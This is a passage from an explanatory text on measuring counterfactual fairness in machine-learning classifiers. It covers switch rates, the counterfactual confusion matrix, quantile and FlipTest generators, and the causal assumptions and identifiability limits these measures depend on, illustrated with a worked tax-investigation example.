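With locals coded as 1, the lender's average total effect is $(1 - 1 + 1 - 1)/4 = 0$ and its switch rate is $4/4 = 1$, as in the previous section. For the tax authority, the average total effect is $(0 - 1 + 0 - 1)/4 = -0.5$ and the switch rate is 0.5. Among these four people, being a local lowers the probability of investigation by 50 percentage points.

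The switch rate minus the absolute value of the average total effect is the share of people whose switches cancel out in the average. Half of that difference is the share whose predictions move against the prevailing direction. This share is zero for the tax authority, where every switch favours locals, and 0.5 for the lender, where two of the four people switch in each direction.

An auditor with separate matrices for the two groups can therefore calculate both total effects and also see where the switches occurred. The auditor could not recover the matrices from the total effects, because many different matrices give the same two totals. A reader also cannot calculate the average total effect from published PSR and NSR values alone. The two rates have different denominators, so the reader also needs the number of positive and negative predictions in each group.

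### What a threshold hides

Most classifiers produce a score and compare it with a threshold, commonly 50 per cent. Pinto and colleagues describe people in one group who score 90 per cent but would score only 55 per cent in the counterfactual. Their predictions stay positive, so the matrix counts them all as consistent, although group membership raises their scores by 35 percentage points. Conversely, a fall of only two points, from 51 to 49 per cent, counts as a switch.

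The total effect computed on scores does not depend on a threshold. For scores between 0 and 1, the mean absolute total effect equals the switch rate averaged over all thresholds. For example, a person whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.55 switches at every threshold between those values, or 35 per cent of the range, and so adds 0.35 to the sum in both calculations.

Pinto and colleagues offer two further measures for scores. The first is the root mean squared counterfactual difference,

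$$\mathrm{RMSCD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(m(x'_i) - m(x_i)\big)^2},$$

where $m(x_i)$ is the model's score for person $i$ and $m(x'_i)$ is the score on the counterfactual features. In the example it is 0.35. Squaring gives extra weight to large changes, so the RMSCD can separate models that share a mean absolute total effect of 0.02. It is 0.02 if everyone's score moves by that amount, and 0.14 if one person in fifty moves from 0 to 1. Like the switch rate, it gives no direction.

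The second measure compares the distribution of the original scores, $P$, with the distribution of the counterfactual scores, $Q$. With $M$ as the average of the two distributions, the Jensen–Shannon counterfactual divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSCD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{M(i)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q(i)\log\frac{Q(i)}{M(i)},$$

where $i$ runs over the possible scores or ranges of scores. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. This does not make the model counterfactually fair, because people can exchange places within an unchanged distribution. The lender approves one local and refuses the other, and would do the same if both were immigrants, but with the two applicants the other way round. The divergence is zero and both decisions switch. An auditor who wants to know about individuals needs a measure that compares each person's two scores, as the RMSCD and the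 mean absolute total effect do.

### The extended matrix

The plain matrix does not show whether the original predictions were correct. Pinto and colleagues add the true outcome in an extended version with eight cells. Each cell's name starts with "true" if the original prediction was correct and "false" if it was wrong.

| True outcome | Stays positive | Switches to negative | Switches to positive | Stays negative |
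|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | true consistent positive | true switched negative | false switched positive | false consistent negative |
| **Negative** | false consistent positive | false switched negative | true switched positive | true consistent negative |

Adding up each column gives the four cells of the plain matrix. An auditor can also compute a switch rate within each type of original prediction. The true positive switch rate, for example, is the share of correct positive predictions that become negative:

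$$\mathrm{TPSR} = \frac{TSN}{TSN + TCP},$$

where $TSN$ is the number of true switched negatives and $TCP$ the number of true consistent positives. The rates for false positives, true negatives and false negatives have the same form.

Suppose Bob, the local with an income of 0.9, and the immigrant with an income of 0.7 are both honest. The tax authority rightly leaves Bob alone but would wrongly investigate him if he were an immigrant, so he is a true negative that switches. It wrongly investigates the immigrant but would rightly leave her alone if she were a local, so she is a false positive that switches. According to Pinto and colleagues, the model works badly for the new group if correct predictions turn wrong, and for the original group if wrong predictions turn right. They find the first pattern more alarming and suggest more training data from the new group may be needed in that case.

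This interpretation assumes that changing the attribute leaves the true outcome unchanged. That is reasonable for Bob's honesty, but less so for the graduates in Kusner's second example, whose later success depends partly on gender discrimination. A graduate who fails as a woman might have succeeded as a man, so a prediction that changes with her gender could be correct in both worlds. The extended matrix would still count one of the predictions as an error.

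### The quantile generator

The matrix can take its counterfactual features from any generator. Valério and colleagues fill it by means of structural causal models. They fit one model to each of many plausible causal graphs and report the range of switch rates that results. Pinto and colleagues use no causal model. They replace a person's feature values with those of someone in a similar position in the other group, in these steps:

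1. **Numerical features.** Among training records with the person's own group and true outcome, find the share of people at or below the person's value. Then find the value with the same share at or below it in the other group, among people with the same outcome. In symbols, a value $v$ becomes
$$v' = F_{b,y}^{-1}\big(F_{a,y}(v)\big),$$
where $F_{a,y}$ is the cumulative distribution of the feature in group $a$ among people with outcome $y$. If the exact value does not occur in the data, the generator interpolates between its neighbours.
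2. **Ordered categories.** Do the same for features such as the degree of a burn, but choose the nearest category that exists.
3. **Yes-or-no features.** Flip a value that is practically impossible in the other group. For example, a pregnant woman's male counterfactual is not pregnant. Flip other values if their frequency among people with the same outcome differs between the groups by at least 0.5.
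4. **Related yes-or-no features.** After each flip, test the remaining features again among people who share the new value, up to a set number of rounds. This can produce several candidates for one person.
5. **Optional filter.** Discard candidates that lie too far from the centre of the group they are meant to join.

Pinto and colleagues illustrate the first step with testosterone. A healthy woman whose level is in the top quarter for healthy women becomes a man in the top quarter for healthy men. Keeping her level unchanged would produce a very unusual man.

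The threshold for yes-or-no features is crude by comparison. If 70 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women have a feature, the difference is 0.4 and nobody's value changes. If the shares are 90 and 30 per cent, the difference is 0.6 and everybody's value changes, because the rule uses only the size of the difference and ignores whether a person has the feature. Men without the feature therefore gain it when they are changed to women, although it is rarer among women. Only 10 per cent of the counterfactual women have it, compared with 30 per cent of real women. A rule that also used the sign of the difference would not give these men the feature.

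A domain expert also has to decide which features may change. Pinto and colleagues describe two extremes. A "naive" generator changes only the protected attribute, so every unaware model passes the test automatically. A "greedy" generator changes every feature that differs between the groups, whatever the reason, and can produce absurd results. For example, most smokers in one of their hospital datasets were men, so turning smokers into non-smokers tended to lower their weight, although giving up smoking is more likely to raise it. They corrected this by first adding counterfactual records with the opposite sex, which balanced men and women among the smokers.

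The plain matrix doesn't require true outcomes, so in principle an auditor can use it on a deployed model before anyone knows how its predictions turned out. But the quantile generator requires the true outcome of every person whose record it changes, so an auditor without outcomes has to use another generator, such as a causal model.

Matching people by recorded outcome can also conceal bias in those records. Suppose past officials recorded fraud for everyone with an income below 0.8, and a model has learned exactly that rule from income alone. Bob earns 0.9 and is recorded as "no fraud", so the generator gives him an income found among immigrants with the same record. All of them earn at least 0.8, so Bob avoids investigation in both worlds. Everyone else's prediction also stays the same, and the switch rate is zero. But according to the causal equation, Bob would have earned 0.7 as an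 immigrant, and the authority would have investigated him.

### FlipTest

In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) had already counted switches in both directions using another generator. To test a hiring model, their method pairs each woman with a man so that the paired people's features are as close as possible overall, which is called an optimal transport mapping. Because an exact pairing is slow to compute and varies greatly between samples, they approximate it with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other.

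The flipset consists of the women who receive a different decision from their male counterparts. Hired women with rejected counterparts make up the positive flipset, which corresponds to SN in the women's matrix. Rejected women with hired counterparts make up the negative flipset, which corresponds to SP.

With a single numerical feature, the optimal pairing matches people by rank, so FlipTest gives the same counterfactuals as the quantile generator would if it did not divide people by outcome. With several features, FlipTest is designed to reproduce the other group's combinations of features, whereas the quantile generator moves each numerical feature separately and can create combinations that are rare in reality.

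An exact pairing of equal numbers of women and men uses every man once, so the number of hired counterparts equals the number of hired men. The difference in size between the two flipsets therefore equals the difference between the numbers of women and men hired. Black and colleagues prove that the flipsets are equal in size if and only if the model satisfies demographic parity on those people. So the signed effect from FlipTest is the raw hiring gap between the groups, including any part that the attribute did not cause.

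If the auditor pairs people only with others who have the same true outcome, equal flipsets correspond to equalized odds, a group measure that requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. The quantile generator also matches people by outcome, so with one numerical feature, its net switches follow gaps in those rates.

FlipTest adds most to a group measure when both flipsets are large. Black and colleagues tested a hiring model that used work experience and hair length and was trained to equalise hiring rates. It hired 27 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. Of 10,000 women, 715 were rejected while their counterparts were hired, and 1,215 were hired while their counterparts were rejected. To see how many flips the approximation alone might cause, they mapped a distribution onto itself, also with 10,000 points, and found 167 flips in one direction and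 148 in the other. The approximation still affected the hiring result, because the flipsets differed by 500 women, or 5 percentage points, whereas with an exact pairing the difference would have equalled the gap in hiring rates, about 3 points.

The method also ranks features by how much they differ between the people in a flipset and their counterparts. The favoured women had much longer hair than their counterparts, by 1.6 standard deviations, and slightly less work experience. The model used long hair as a stand-in for being a woman, which helped long-haired applicants and harmed short-haired ones. Black and colleagues warn that the ranking shows only an association, but in this case the model's weights confirmed that hair length was responsible.

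They also compared their pairing with Kusner's causal model on the law school data, using a classifier that took race as an input. Changing the race of black applicants switched 811 of them from a negative to a positive prediction with the causal counterfactuals and 835 with the pairing. Neither method switched any from positive to negative. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers one dataset with few features. On records of heart patients, Pinto and colleagues found a switch rate of 36 per cent with the quantile generator and 21 per cent with FlipTest's network for the same model. Because the switch rate depends on both the model and the generator, an auditor should report both.

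The switch rate can miss a classifier's reliance on features that the generator leaves unchanged. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, measured the switch rate, which they call counterfactual disparity, on celebrity portraits edited to change the person's apparent sex. The edits were meant to alter features such as beards and jawlines and to preserve those that sex does not cause, such as hair length. Training a classifier to give the same answer for both versions of a face reduced the switch rate from 10.3 to 2.5 per cent, but the largest gap between the sexes in the rates that equalized odds compares rose from 47 to 51 percentage points. Jung and colleagues explain that a classifier can rely on hair length and still give both versions of a face the same answer. FlipTest changes hair length along with sex, so it can detect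 this reliance.

### Similar names for other measures

The counterfactual confusion matrix is built by changing an applicant's sex and recording the model's decision. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness Setting*, use the term "counterfactual flips" for a test that runs in the opposite direction. They change a rejected applicant's features until the model approves the loan, then use a second classifier to infer the applicant's sex from the new features. A flip occurs if the inferred sex has changed. This measures whether rejected applicants need features associated with the other sex to get approval.

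The phrase "counterfactual false positive rate" is easier to confuse with the rates in the matrix. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, use it for models that help people decide when to intervene, for example by investigating a report of child neglect. For group $a$, the rate is

$$P\big(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid Y^0 = 0,\, A = a\big),$$

where $Y^0$ is the outcome a person would have had without the intervention. Everyone keeps their recorded sex or race, and the analyst changes the treatment decision instead.

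Their example is a model that predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Suppose there are ten boys and ten girls, and four of each would fail without help. The model correctly identifies all eight. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and two of the four boys at risk get a tutor and pass. The recorded results therefore show that the model wrongly flagged two of the eight boys who passed, a false positive rate of 25 per cent for boys and zero for girls. But the model made no mistakes about what would have happened to either sex without tutoring.

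*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) builds on this work with a method for adjusting an existing model until its counterfactual error rates are approximately equal across groups. Nobody can observe how tutored pupils would have done without a tutor, so this approach also requires the untestable assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to help and the outcome. It does not require an account of how sex or race shapes a person's features.

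Coston and colleagues argue that using counterfactuals of the protected attribute can do harm in such settings. They describe a girl who is likely to fail because parents or teachers have given her less support than they would have given a boy. If the school treated her as though she had been male all along, it might deny her a tutor she needs. A model that flags her but would not have flagged her as a boy adds a switch to negative to the counterfactual confusion matrix. The error rates of Coston and colleagues count the same flag as correct, because she would fail without a tutor.

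## What must be assumed before either measure can be computed

An auditor can run a model on Bob's actual record, but no dataset contains the record he would have had as an immigrant. A counterfactual generator has to supply it, so both measures depend on the generator's assumptions.

Collecting more data does not remove this dependence. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, follow Pearl in separating three levels of causal question: what tends to occur together, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened to a particular person. Answers at one level do not generally settle questions at the next, so even a perfect experiment can leave a counterfactual question unanswered. Each participant in an ordinary randomised trial experiences only one of the alternatives, so the trial reveals averages but not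 what the other alternative would have done to the same person. This limits Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that randomised trials could supply counterfactual data in some settings.

### Two causal models that fit the same records

It would be convenient if a correct causal graph were enough. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, prove that it is not. If the protected attribute affects the outcome through at least one other feature, observational data cannot determine an individual's total effect, even with a complete graph and no hidden common causes. They show this with two models of salaries at a startup, and the same construction works for the tax example. Consider two equations for income:

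$$\text{Income} = 0.5 + 0.2N + U \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Income} = 0.5 + 0.2N + (1 - 2N)\,U.$$

In the second equation, whatever raises an immigrant's income lowers a local's by the same amount. Suppose that in both groups $U$ is 0.2 for half the people and −0.2 for the other half.

| Equation | $U$ | Income as an immigrant | Income as a local |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| First | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
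| Second | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Second | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Both equations produce the same records, in which half the immigrants earn 0.7 and half earn 0.3, while half the locals earn 0.9 and half earn 0.5. But Bob, who earns 0.9, would have earned 0.7 as an immigrant under the first equation and 0.3 under the second. If the authority investigates everyone with an income below 0.6, the switch rate is 0 under the first equation and 1 under the second. The average total effect on the decision is zero in both cases.

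The auditor can estimate the average total effect because it compares two averages, one for each value of the attribute, and each can be estimated from the people who have that value, provided the groups are otherwise comparable. The switch rate also depends on which two decisions belong to the same person. According to the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), the simplest counterfactual quantity that cannot be identified is the probability that a person would get one outcome under one value of the attribute and the opposite outcome under the other. The switch rate is the sum of two such probabilities.

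An auditor can still limit the switch rate to a range. Let $p_1$ be the rate of positive predictions if everyone had $A = 1$, let $p_0$ be the rate if everyone had $A = 0$, and let $q$ be the unknown share who would get a positive prediction either way. Then $\mathrm{SR} = p_1 + p_0 - 2q$. The share $q$ cannot exceed the smaller of the two rates, and it cannot be below $p_1 + p_0 - 1$ or below zero. Hence

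$$|p_1 - p_0| \;\le\; \mathrm{SR} \;\le\; \min(p_1 + p_0,\; 2 - p_1 - p_0).$$

With both rates at 0.5, as in the example, the range runs from 0 to 1, so the auditor learns nothing from it. With rates of 0.05 and 0.03, it runs from 0.02 to 0.08, which may be narrow enough to be useful. The lower limit is exact if we assume that the attribute never moves anyone against the prevailing direction. Methods for more complicated graphs likewise search all causal models that fit the data and report the smallest and largest answers. According to *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), which includes bounds for COMPAS, the range should widen as the analyst drops assumptions and admits more models.

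Computing a single value for the switch rate or the mean absolute total effect therefore usually requires assumptions about the structural equations as well as the causal graph.

### A correct causal graph

The graph determines which features the generator changes. In the earlier variant of the tax example, most of what locals gain comes through their occupations. If an analyst leaves out the arrow from nationality to occupation, the generator keeps Bob's occupation fixed. The analyst then measures the same small effect as one who deliberately exempts occupation, but in this case nobody has argued that the exemption is fair.

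Data can rule out some graphs, but Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues point out that observational data cannot distinguish between graphs that imply the same statistical independences. The direction of some arrows therefore has to come from knowledge of the field. Valério and colleagues deal with this by computing a range of results across plausible graphs.

Comparing the generated records with real ones is a weak check. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) reports a simulation in which one person received different counterfactual features under the correct graph and under two wrong ones, in which the direction of influence between two features differed. Yet under all three graphs, the overall distribution of generated records was close to that of the real target group. A generator can therefore produce a realistic population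 of immigrants and still give Bob the wrong counterfactual features.

### No hidden common cause

In the earlier case, locals are older than immigrants, and their experience makes their average $U$ 0.05 higher. An analyst who does not know people's ages sees an income gap of 0.25 and attributes all of it to nationality. The analyst then estimates Bob's counterfactual income as 0.65 instead of 0.70, and the total effect of nationality on fraud scores as 0.25 instead of 0.20. If ages are available and explain the whole difference in $U$, the analyst can get the correct figures by comparing locals and immigrants of the same age.

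Race and sex can be associated with other variables in a dataset even when nothing in the dataset seems to cause them. Kusner and colleagues proposed treating any causes of a protected attribute as protected too, so a mother's race would be protected along with her child's. Plečko and Bareinboim consider this too demanding, because it requires the analyst to measure all those causes. They tested two common datasets and found that race was associated with age and sex in the COMPAS records, and sex was associated with age and race in the Adult census data, all with p-values below 0.001. Neither dataset contained variables that would explain the associations.

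One explanation is how people enter a dataset. If the tax authority keeps records only for people with incomes of at least 0.6, every recorded immigrant has a $U$ of at least 0.1 and every recorded local has a $U$ of at least −0.1. Nationality and $U$ are then correlated in the records even if they are independent in the population. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) argue that the protected attribute almost always influences who appears in such datasets, and that an ordinary causal graph does not represent this influence.

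Hidden causes can also link two features to each other. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, tested how much harm this does to a model built to be counterfactually fair. Their first experiment used American law school data, with race affecting both earlier grades and entrance test scores, and grades affecting test scores. It went as follows:

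1. They fitted equations on the assumption that the background factors behind grades and test scores were unrelated. They then trained a model to predict first-year grades from those factors alone, which made it fair under the fitted equations.
2. They fitted the equations again, this time assuming a correlation $p$ between the two background factors. The data cannot reveal $p$, so they tried values across the range from −1 to 1.
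3. They treated the second set of equations as the truth, used it to generate counterfactual students, and ran the model on them.
4. They averaged the squared differences between the actual and counterfactual predictions. This is the square of the RMSCD from the previous section.

Unfairness rose noticeably as $p$ moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight model misfit caused the rise near zero and that numerical instability caused the rise near 1.

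The small change over most of the range is less surprising than it looks, because in a linear model the errors cancel. Write grades as $G = bA + \varepsilon_G$ and test scores as $L = cA + dG + \varepsilon_L$, and suppose a hidden cause makes $\varepsilon_L$ rise by $h$ on average for each unit of $\varepsilon_G$. A regression overstates the effect of grades, giving $d + h$, and gives $c - bh$ for race. When $A$ rises by 1, the predicted change in the test score is

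$$(c - bh) + (d + h)\,b = c + db,$$

which is the true change. The unfairness in the experiment presumably came from the polynomial terms in the equations or from the fitting. A hidden link between features would still distort a split into direct and indirect effects, and the cancellation requires race itself to have no hidden common cause with either feature. The error of 0.05 in Bob's counterfactual income does not cancel.

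A second experiment used the 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. The model predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, with race as the protected attribute. Three features have three correlations, so a search algorithm looked for the most harmful combination below a set limit. The pattern resembled that in the law school data. In both experiments, the fair model's measured unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary models, one with race as an input and one without. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because, for the ordinary models, Kilbertus and colleagues measured how far predictions on the real records differed from the fair model's predictions, not how far the ordinary models' predictions moved when race changed.

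The method can be useful even without a confident estimate of the hidden correlation. An auditor can find the smallest correlation $p$ that would make a model unacceptable and ask experts whether one that strong is plausible.

### Background factors that the record reveals

The analyst can recover Bob's background factor from his income by running the equation backwards. Zhou and colleagues assume that this works for everyone. It can also work in models with many features. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) proves that the whole system can be run backwards if each feature's equation can be run backwards once that feature's causes are known. The analyst recovers the first feature's background factor, uses the first feature to recover the second factor, and continues in causal order.

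Many ordinary records fail this condition. Suppose the tax authority knows only whether an income is at least 0.8. A local with a "yes" has a $U$ of at least 0.1, but an immigrant needs a $U$ of at least 0.3 to get a "yes". If $U$ is spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, this local would have a one in three chance of a "yes" as an immigrant, so we can't tell whether the individual decision would switch. Zhou and colleagues expect that an exact match is unnecessary in practice as long as the features carry a lot of information about the background factors.

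Some methods do not preserve all of the background factors. The method in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) draws fresh random values for some of them in the counterfactual world, so "changing" a person's attribute to the value it already has can alter the record. A switch rate computed this way mixes the effect of the attribute with random variation.

Requiring reversible equations is not enough to identify the counterfactuals either, since both equations in the table of incomes can be run backwards. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) gives the missing condition that all models that fit the data must recover the same background factor, apart from a reversible relabelling. Measuring $U$ on another scale does not change the counterfactuals if the analyst uses that scale for everyone. The second income equation reverses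 the scale only for locals, so it matches them with the wrong immigrants.

### When matching ranks gives the right counterfactual

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues state a condition that rules out such reversals for a single feature. The background factor must be independent of the feature's causes, and the feature must either always rise or always fall as that factor increases, whatever the values of those causes. The counterfactual is then unique, and the analyst can find it by matching people by rank, without knowing the equation.

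To see why, let $X = f(A, U)$, where $f$ increases with $U$ in both groups and $U$ is continuous and independent of $A$. Take someone in group $a$ with background factor $u$ and feature value $v = f(a, u)$. Because $f$ is increasing, the people in group $a$ at or below $v$ are those whose background factor is at or below $u$:

$$F_a(v) = P\big(f(a, U) \le f(a, u)\big) = P(U \le u).$$

The same argument in group $b$ gives $F_b\big(f(b, u)\big) = P(U \le u)$. The two shares are equal, so the structural counterfactual is

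$$f(b, u) = F_b^{-1}\big(F_a(v)\big),$$

which is the value at the same rank in the other group. If $U$ is spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, locals earn from 0.7 to 1.1 and immigrants from 0.5 to 0.9. Bob's income of 0.9 is the median for locals, and the median for immigrants is 0.7, as the equation requires.

Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, call this the quantile preservation assumption and note that researchers have long debated it. Under this assumption, the person with the third-highest income among locals would hold the equivalent position among immigrants. Someone whose skills are valuable to locals and worthless to immigrants would violate it.

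If nationality affects education and education affects income, matching each feature separately is not enough, because income then depends on two background factors and one rank cannot preserve both. The analyst has to match education first, find Bob's income rank among locals with his education, and then take the income at that rank among immigrants with his counterfactual education. Plečko and Meinshausen's method follows this order. Because the quantile generator matches each feature separately, it reproduces the structural counterfactual only if each feature depends on the attribute and a single background factor of its own.

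Methods that move all the features at once, as FlipTest does, need a multidimensional version of rank. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) shows that optimal transport recovers the structural counterfactuals in some cases, including linear models, where changing the attribute shifts everyone's features by the same amounts. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the idea of a preserved order to several dimensions. It is still an assumption that the order is preserved, and a good fit to the records does not confirm it.

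The quantile generator matches people within outcome labels, so it needs the stronger condition that the background factor is independent of the attribute among people with the same outcome. In the earlier example, officials recorded fraud for everyone with an income below 0.8. With $U$ again spread from 0 to 0.4, locals recorded as "no fraud" have $U$ between 0.1 and 0.4, while immigrants with that label have $U$ between 0.3 and 0.4. Bob is a third of the way up this group of locals. The immigrant a third of the way up the matching group earns about 0.83, so the generator overstates Bob's counterfactual income by 0.13 and misses the switch.

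The stronger condition holds if the attribute does not influence the outcome. In Kusner's insurance example, accidents depend only on aggressive driving, so matching drivers within accident records does not distort the comparison. In another case, the outcome causes the features, as when a disease changes a blood test. If the blood test's other background factors are independent of sex and the disease, matching within diagnoses gives the counterfactual with the diagnosis held fixed. This is a valid path-specific comparison, but not the total effect.

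### Comparable people in both groups

All these methods need people in each group with similar background factors. Suppose the records contain locals with $U$ from 0 to 0.6 but no immigrants with $U$ above 0.4. A local with an income of 1.2 would have earned 1.0 as an immigrant, but no recorded immigrant earns more than 0.9. A fitted equation has to extrapolate to estimate that income, and the records can't be used to check whether the equation still holds at that level. Rank matching gives wrong results for everyone, because the same rank no longer means the same $U$. If $U$ is spread evenly within each group, Bob is now a third of the way up the locals, so he is matched to an immigrant who earns about 0.63 instead of the correct 0.70.

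Small groups cause a milder version of this problem. With 20 immigrants in the data, each one represents 5 percentage points of rank, and a single unusual income can change the counterfactuals of many locals.

Zhou and colleagues warn that a predictor can perform much worse on inputs unlike its training data. If a generator produces such inputs as counterfactual records, some of the switches may reflect the audited model's erratic predictions on records that no real person would have.

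### How errors in the generator carry over

No generator will be exact, so it matters how far its mistakes alter the result. For scores there is a simple limit. Let $x$ be a person's recorded features, $x'$ the true counterfactual features and $\tilde{x}'$ the generated ones. Suppose $\tilde{x}'$ is never further than $e$ from $x'$, and that the model's score $m$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between features. Then for each person

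$$\Big|\,|m(x) - m(\tilde{x}')| - |m(x) - m(x')|\,\Big| \;\le\; |m(\tilde{x}') - m(x')| \;\le\; Le.$$

The first step holds because moving one end of an interval changes its length by no more than the distance moved. Averaged over people, the measured mean absolute total effect and the measured average total effect are each wrong by at most $Le$. If errors vary between people, the average error can replace $e$.

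In the tax example, the fraud score is 1 minus income, so $L = 1$. The analyst who ignored age got every counterfactual income and the total effect wrong by 0.05, which is exactly the limit for the total effect. An auditor does not know $e$ but can ask how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. The limit is useless for models whose scores jump, such as decision trees, because no finite $L$ covers a jump.

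A yes-or-no decision jumps at the threshold, so the error in the counterfactual confusion matrix has no bound of this form. If every local would have had an income of 0.799 as an immigrant and the generator gives 0.801, an error of 0.002 hides every switch among locals with incomes of at least 0.8. But the generated decision can be wrong only if the generated score is within $Le$ of the threshold, so the error in the switch rate is at most the share of people with scores that close. If that share is 6 per cent and the measured switch rate is 10 per cent, the true rate could be anywhere from 4 to 16 per cent.

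Zhou and colleagues prove a result that looks almost the same but concerns something else. They correct an unfair predictor $\phi$ by averaging its prediction on a person's recorded features with its prediction on the generated counterfactual features, weighted by the share of people with each value of the attribute:

$$\phi_{\mathrm{PCF}}(x, a) = P(A = a)\,\phi(x, a) + P(A = 1 - a)\,\phi(\tilde{x}', 1 - a).$$

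The corrected predictor is counterfactually fair if the counterfactuals are perfect, and its true mean absolute total effect is at most $Le$ if their errors are at most $e$. This bounds the corrected model's unfairness, whereas the derivation above bounds the measurement error for any model with sufficiently smooth scores.

The two can be confused when a developer uses the same generator to correct a model and to audit it. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the generator shifts incomes by 0.25 when the correct shift is 0.20. Bob's corrected score is the average of 0.10 and 0.35, or 0.225. The generator gives him an income of 0.65 as an immigrant, and the corrected score for an immigrant with that income is also 0.225, so the audit finds no effect. His true counterfactual income is 0.70, for which the corrected score is 0.175. The model is still unfair by 0.05, but the audit cannot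 detect this because it uses the same wrong shift as the correction. A developer who corrects a model this way should have someone test it with an independently built generator.

### Biased records

Even a perfect generator starts from recorded data, which may be biased. Fawkes and colleagues examined how much three kinds of data bias can alter fairness measures. Labels may be poor measures of what an organisation wants to know, as when a company uses biased performance reviews to measure staff quality. The data may omit some people, such as past applicants whom a bank refused. The organisation's other policies may also influence outcomes, as when a high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default. Among benchmark datasets linked to a real decision, they judged that 69 per cent had poor labels, 85 per cent omitted people, 85 per cent had outcomes influenced by other policies, and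 all had at least one of these problems.

They then trained 18 classifiers on each of 14 datasets, one for each pairing of three model types with six group fairness measures that the classifier had to satisfy. For each classifier, they assumed a small amount of bias and computed the worst value of the fairness measure compatible with the data. In one example from the Adult data, they allowed up to 5 per cent of labels to be wrong and up to 5 per cent of the population to be missing. In the worst case, a classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds could then violate it by the largest amount possible. Across the datasets, demographic parity was the most robust measure, and measures of whether predictions come true equally often in each group were the most fragile. These results are worst-case bounds, not estimates of typical error, and auditors who know more about the bias can tighten them.

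Most of the study concerns group measures, but its reasoning also applies to counterfactual ones. Demographic parity is robust to wrong labels because it does not use them. The total effect of a trained model and the plain counterfactual confusion matrix do not use labels either, so wrong labels in the audit data do not change them if the generator also ignores labels.

In an appendix, Fawkes and colleagues found that when people are missing from the data, the possible error in both the switch rate and the average total effect grows linearly with the missing share. For example, if 5 per cent of people are missing and the switch rate among the rest is 10 per cent, the rate for everyone lies between 9.5 per cent, if none of the missing would switch, and 14.5 per cent, if all would. This effect is much milder than in the equalized odds example, but the calculation treats the 10 per cent as known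 and so excludes any further error from the causal model.

### Whether anyone can intervene on race or sex

The equations treat nationality as something an analyst can set to another value while everything else about the mechanism stays the same, but it is unclear what changing someone's nationality means. If Bob gave up his citizenship tomorrow, his income might not change at all. If he had been born abroad, his schooling, language and family would have been different, and he might not be the same person. The figure of 0.2 must refer to a particular change, which the equation does not specify.

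Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, give two reasons why this difficulty is worse for race. It is often unclear what an intervention on someone's race would be. Social categories also overlap with other recorded features. In American census data, for example, people often define birthplace, ethnicity and race in terms of one another. A structural causal model must be modular, meaning that an analyst can change one equation and leave the others intact. If someone's race consists partly of their birthplace, an analyst cannot change race and calculate its effect on birthplace separately.

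One reply is to intervene on what a decision-maker perceives. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, discusses the fuzzy language of "perceived" group membership and cites a randomised study in India in which teachers gave lower marks to exams that seemed to come from lower-caste children. The intervention is clear because a researcher can change the apparent caste on an exam paper. But it leaves the child's answers unchanged, so it measures direct discrimination and cannot be used to estimate a total effect that includes the influence of caste on schooling.

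Fawkes and colleagues mention a more cautious option: treating the attribute only as a group label and giving the arrows from it no causal meaning. Group measures can still be used, but the total effect and the counterfactual confusion matrix can no longer be interpreted as describing what would have happened to a person. An auditor could also report how a model treats matched records from different groups, as FlipTest does.

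Bynum and colleagues propose a different kind of counterfactual, the backtracking counterfactual, which leaves every equation unchanged and explains a different outcome by different starting conditions. The analyst keeps a person's protected attribute fixed, supposes that the decision had gone the other way, and works out which values of the background factors could account for it. In the tax example, an immigrant with $U = 0.2$ earns 0.7 and is investigated. To avoid investigation she would need a $U$ of at least 0.3, while a local needs only 0.1. This comparison shows the same disadvantage of 0.2, and the analyst doesn't have to work out what she would have earned as a local.

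This idea is the basis for criteria for opportunity and effort. The analyst first chooses an opportunity set, the factors that a person could change and that ought to matter for the decision. A predictor gives a person equal opportunity if, for each outcome, the factor values that would lead to it have the same distribution for that person as for the population. The effort required is the distance between the person's present values and those that would change the decision.

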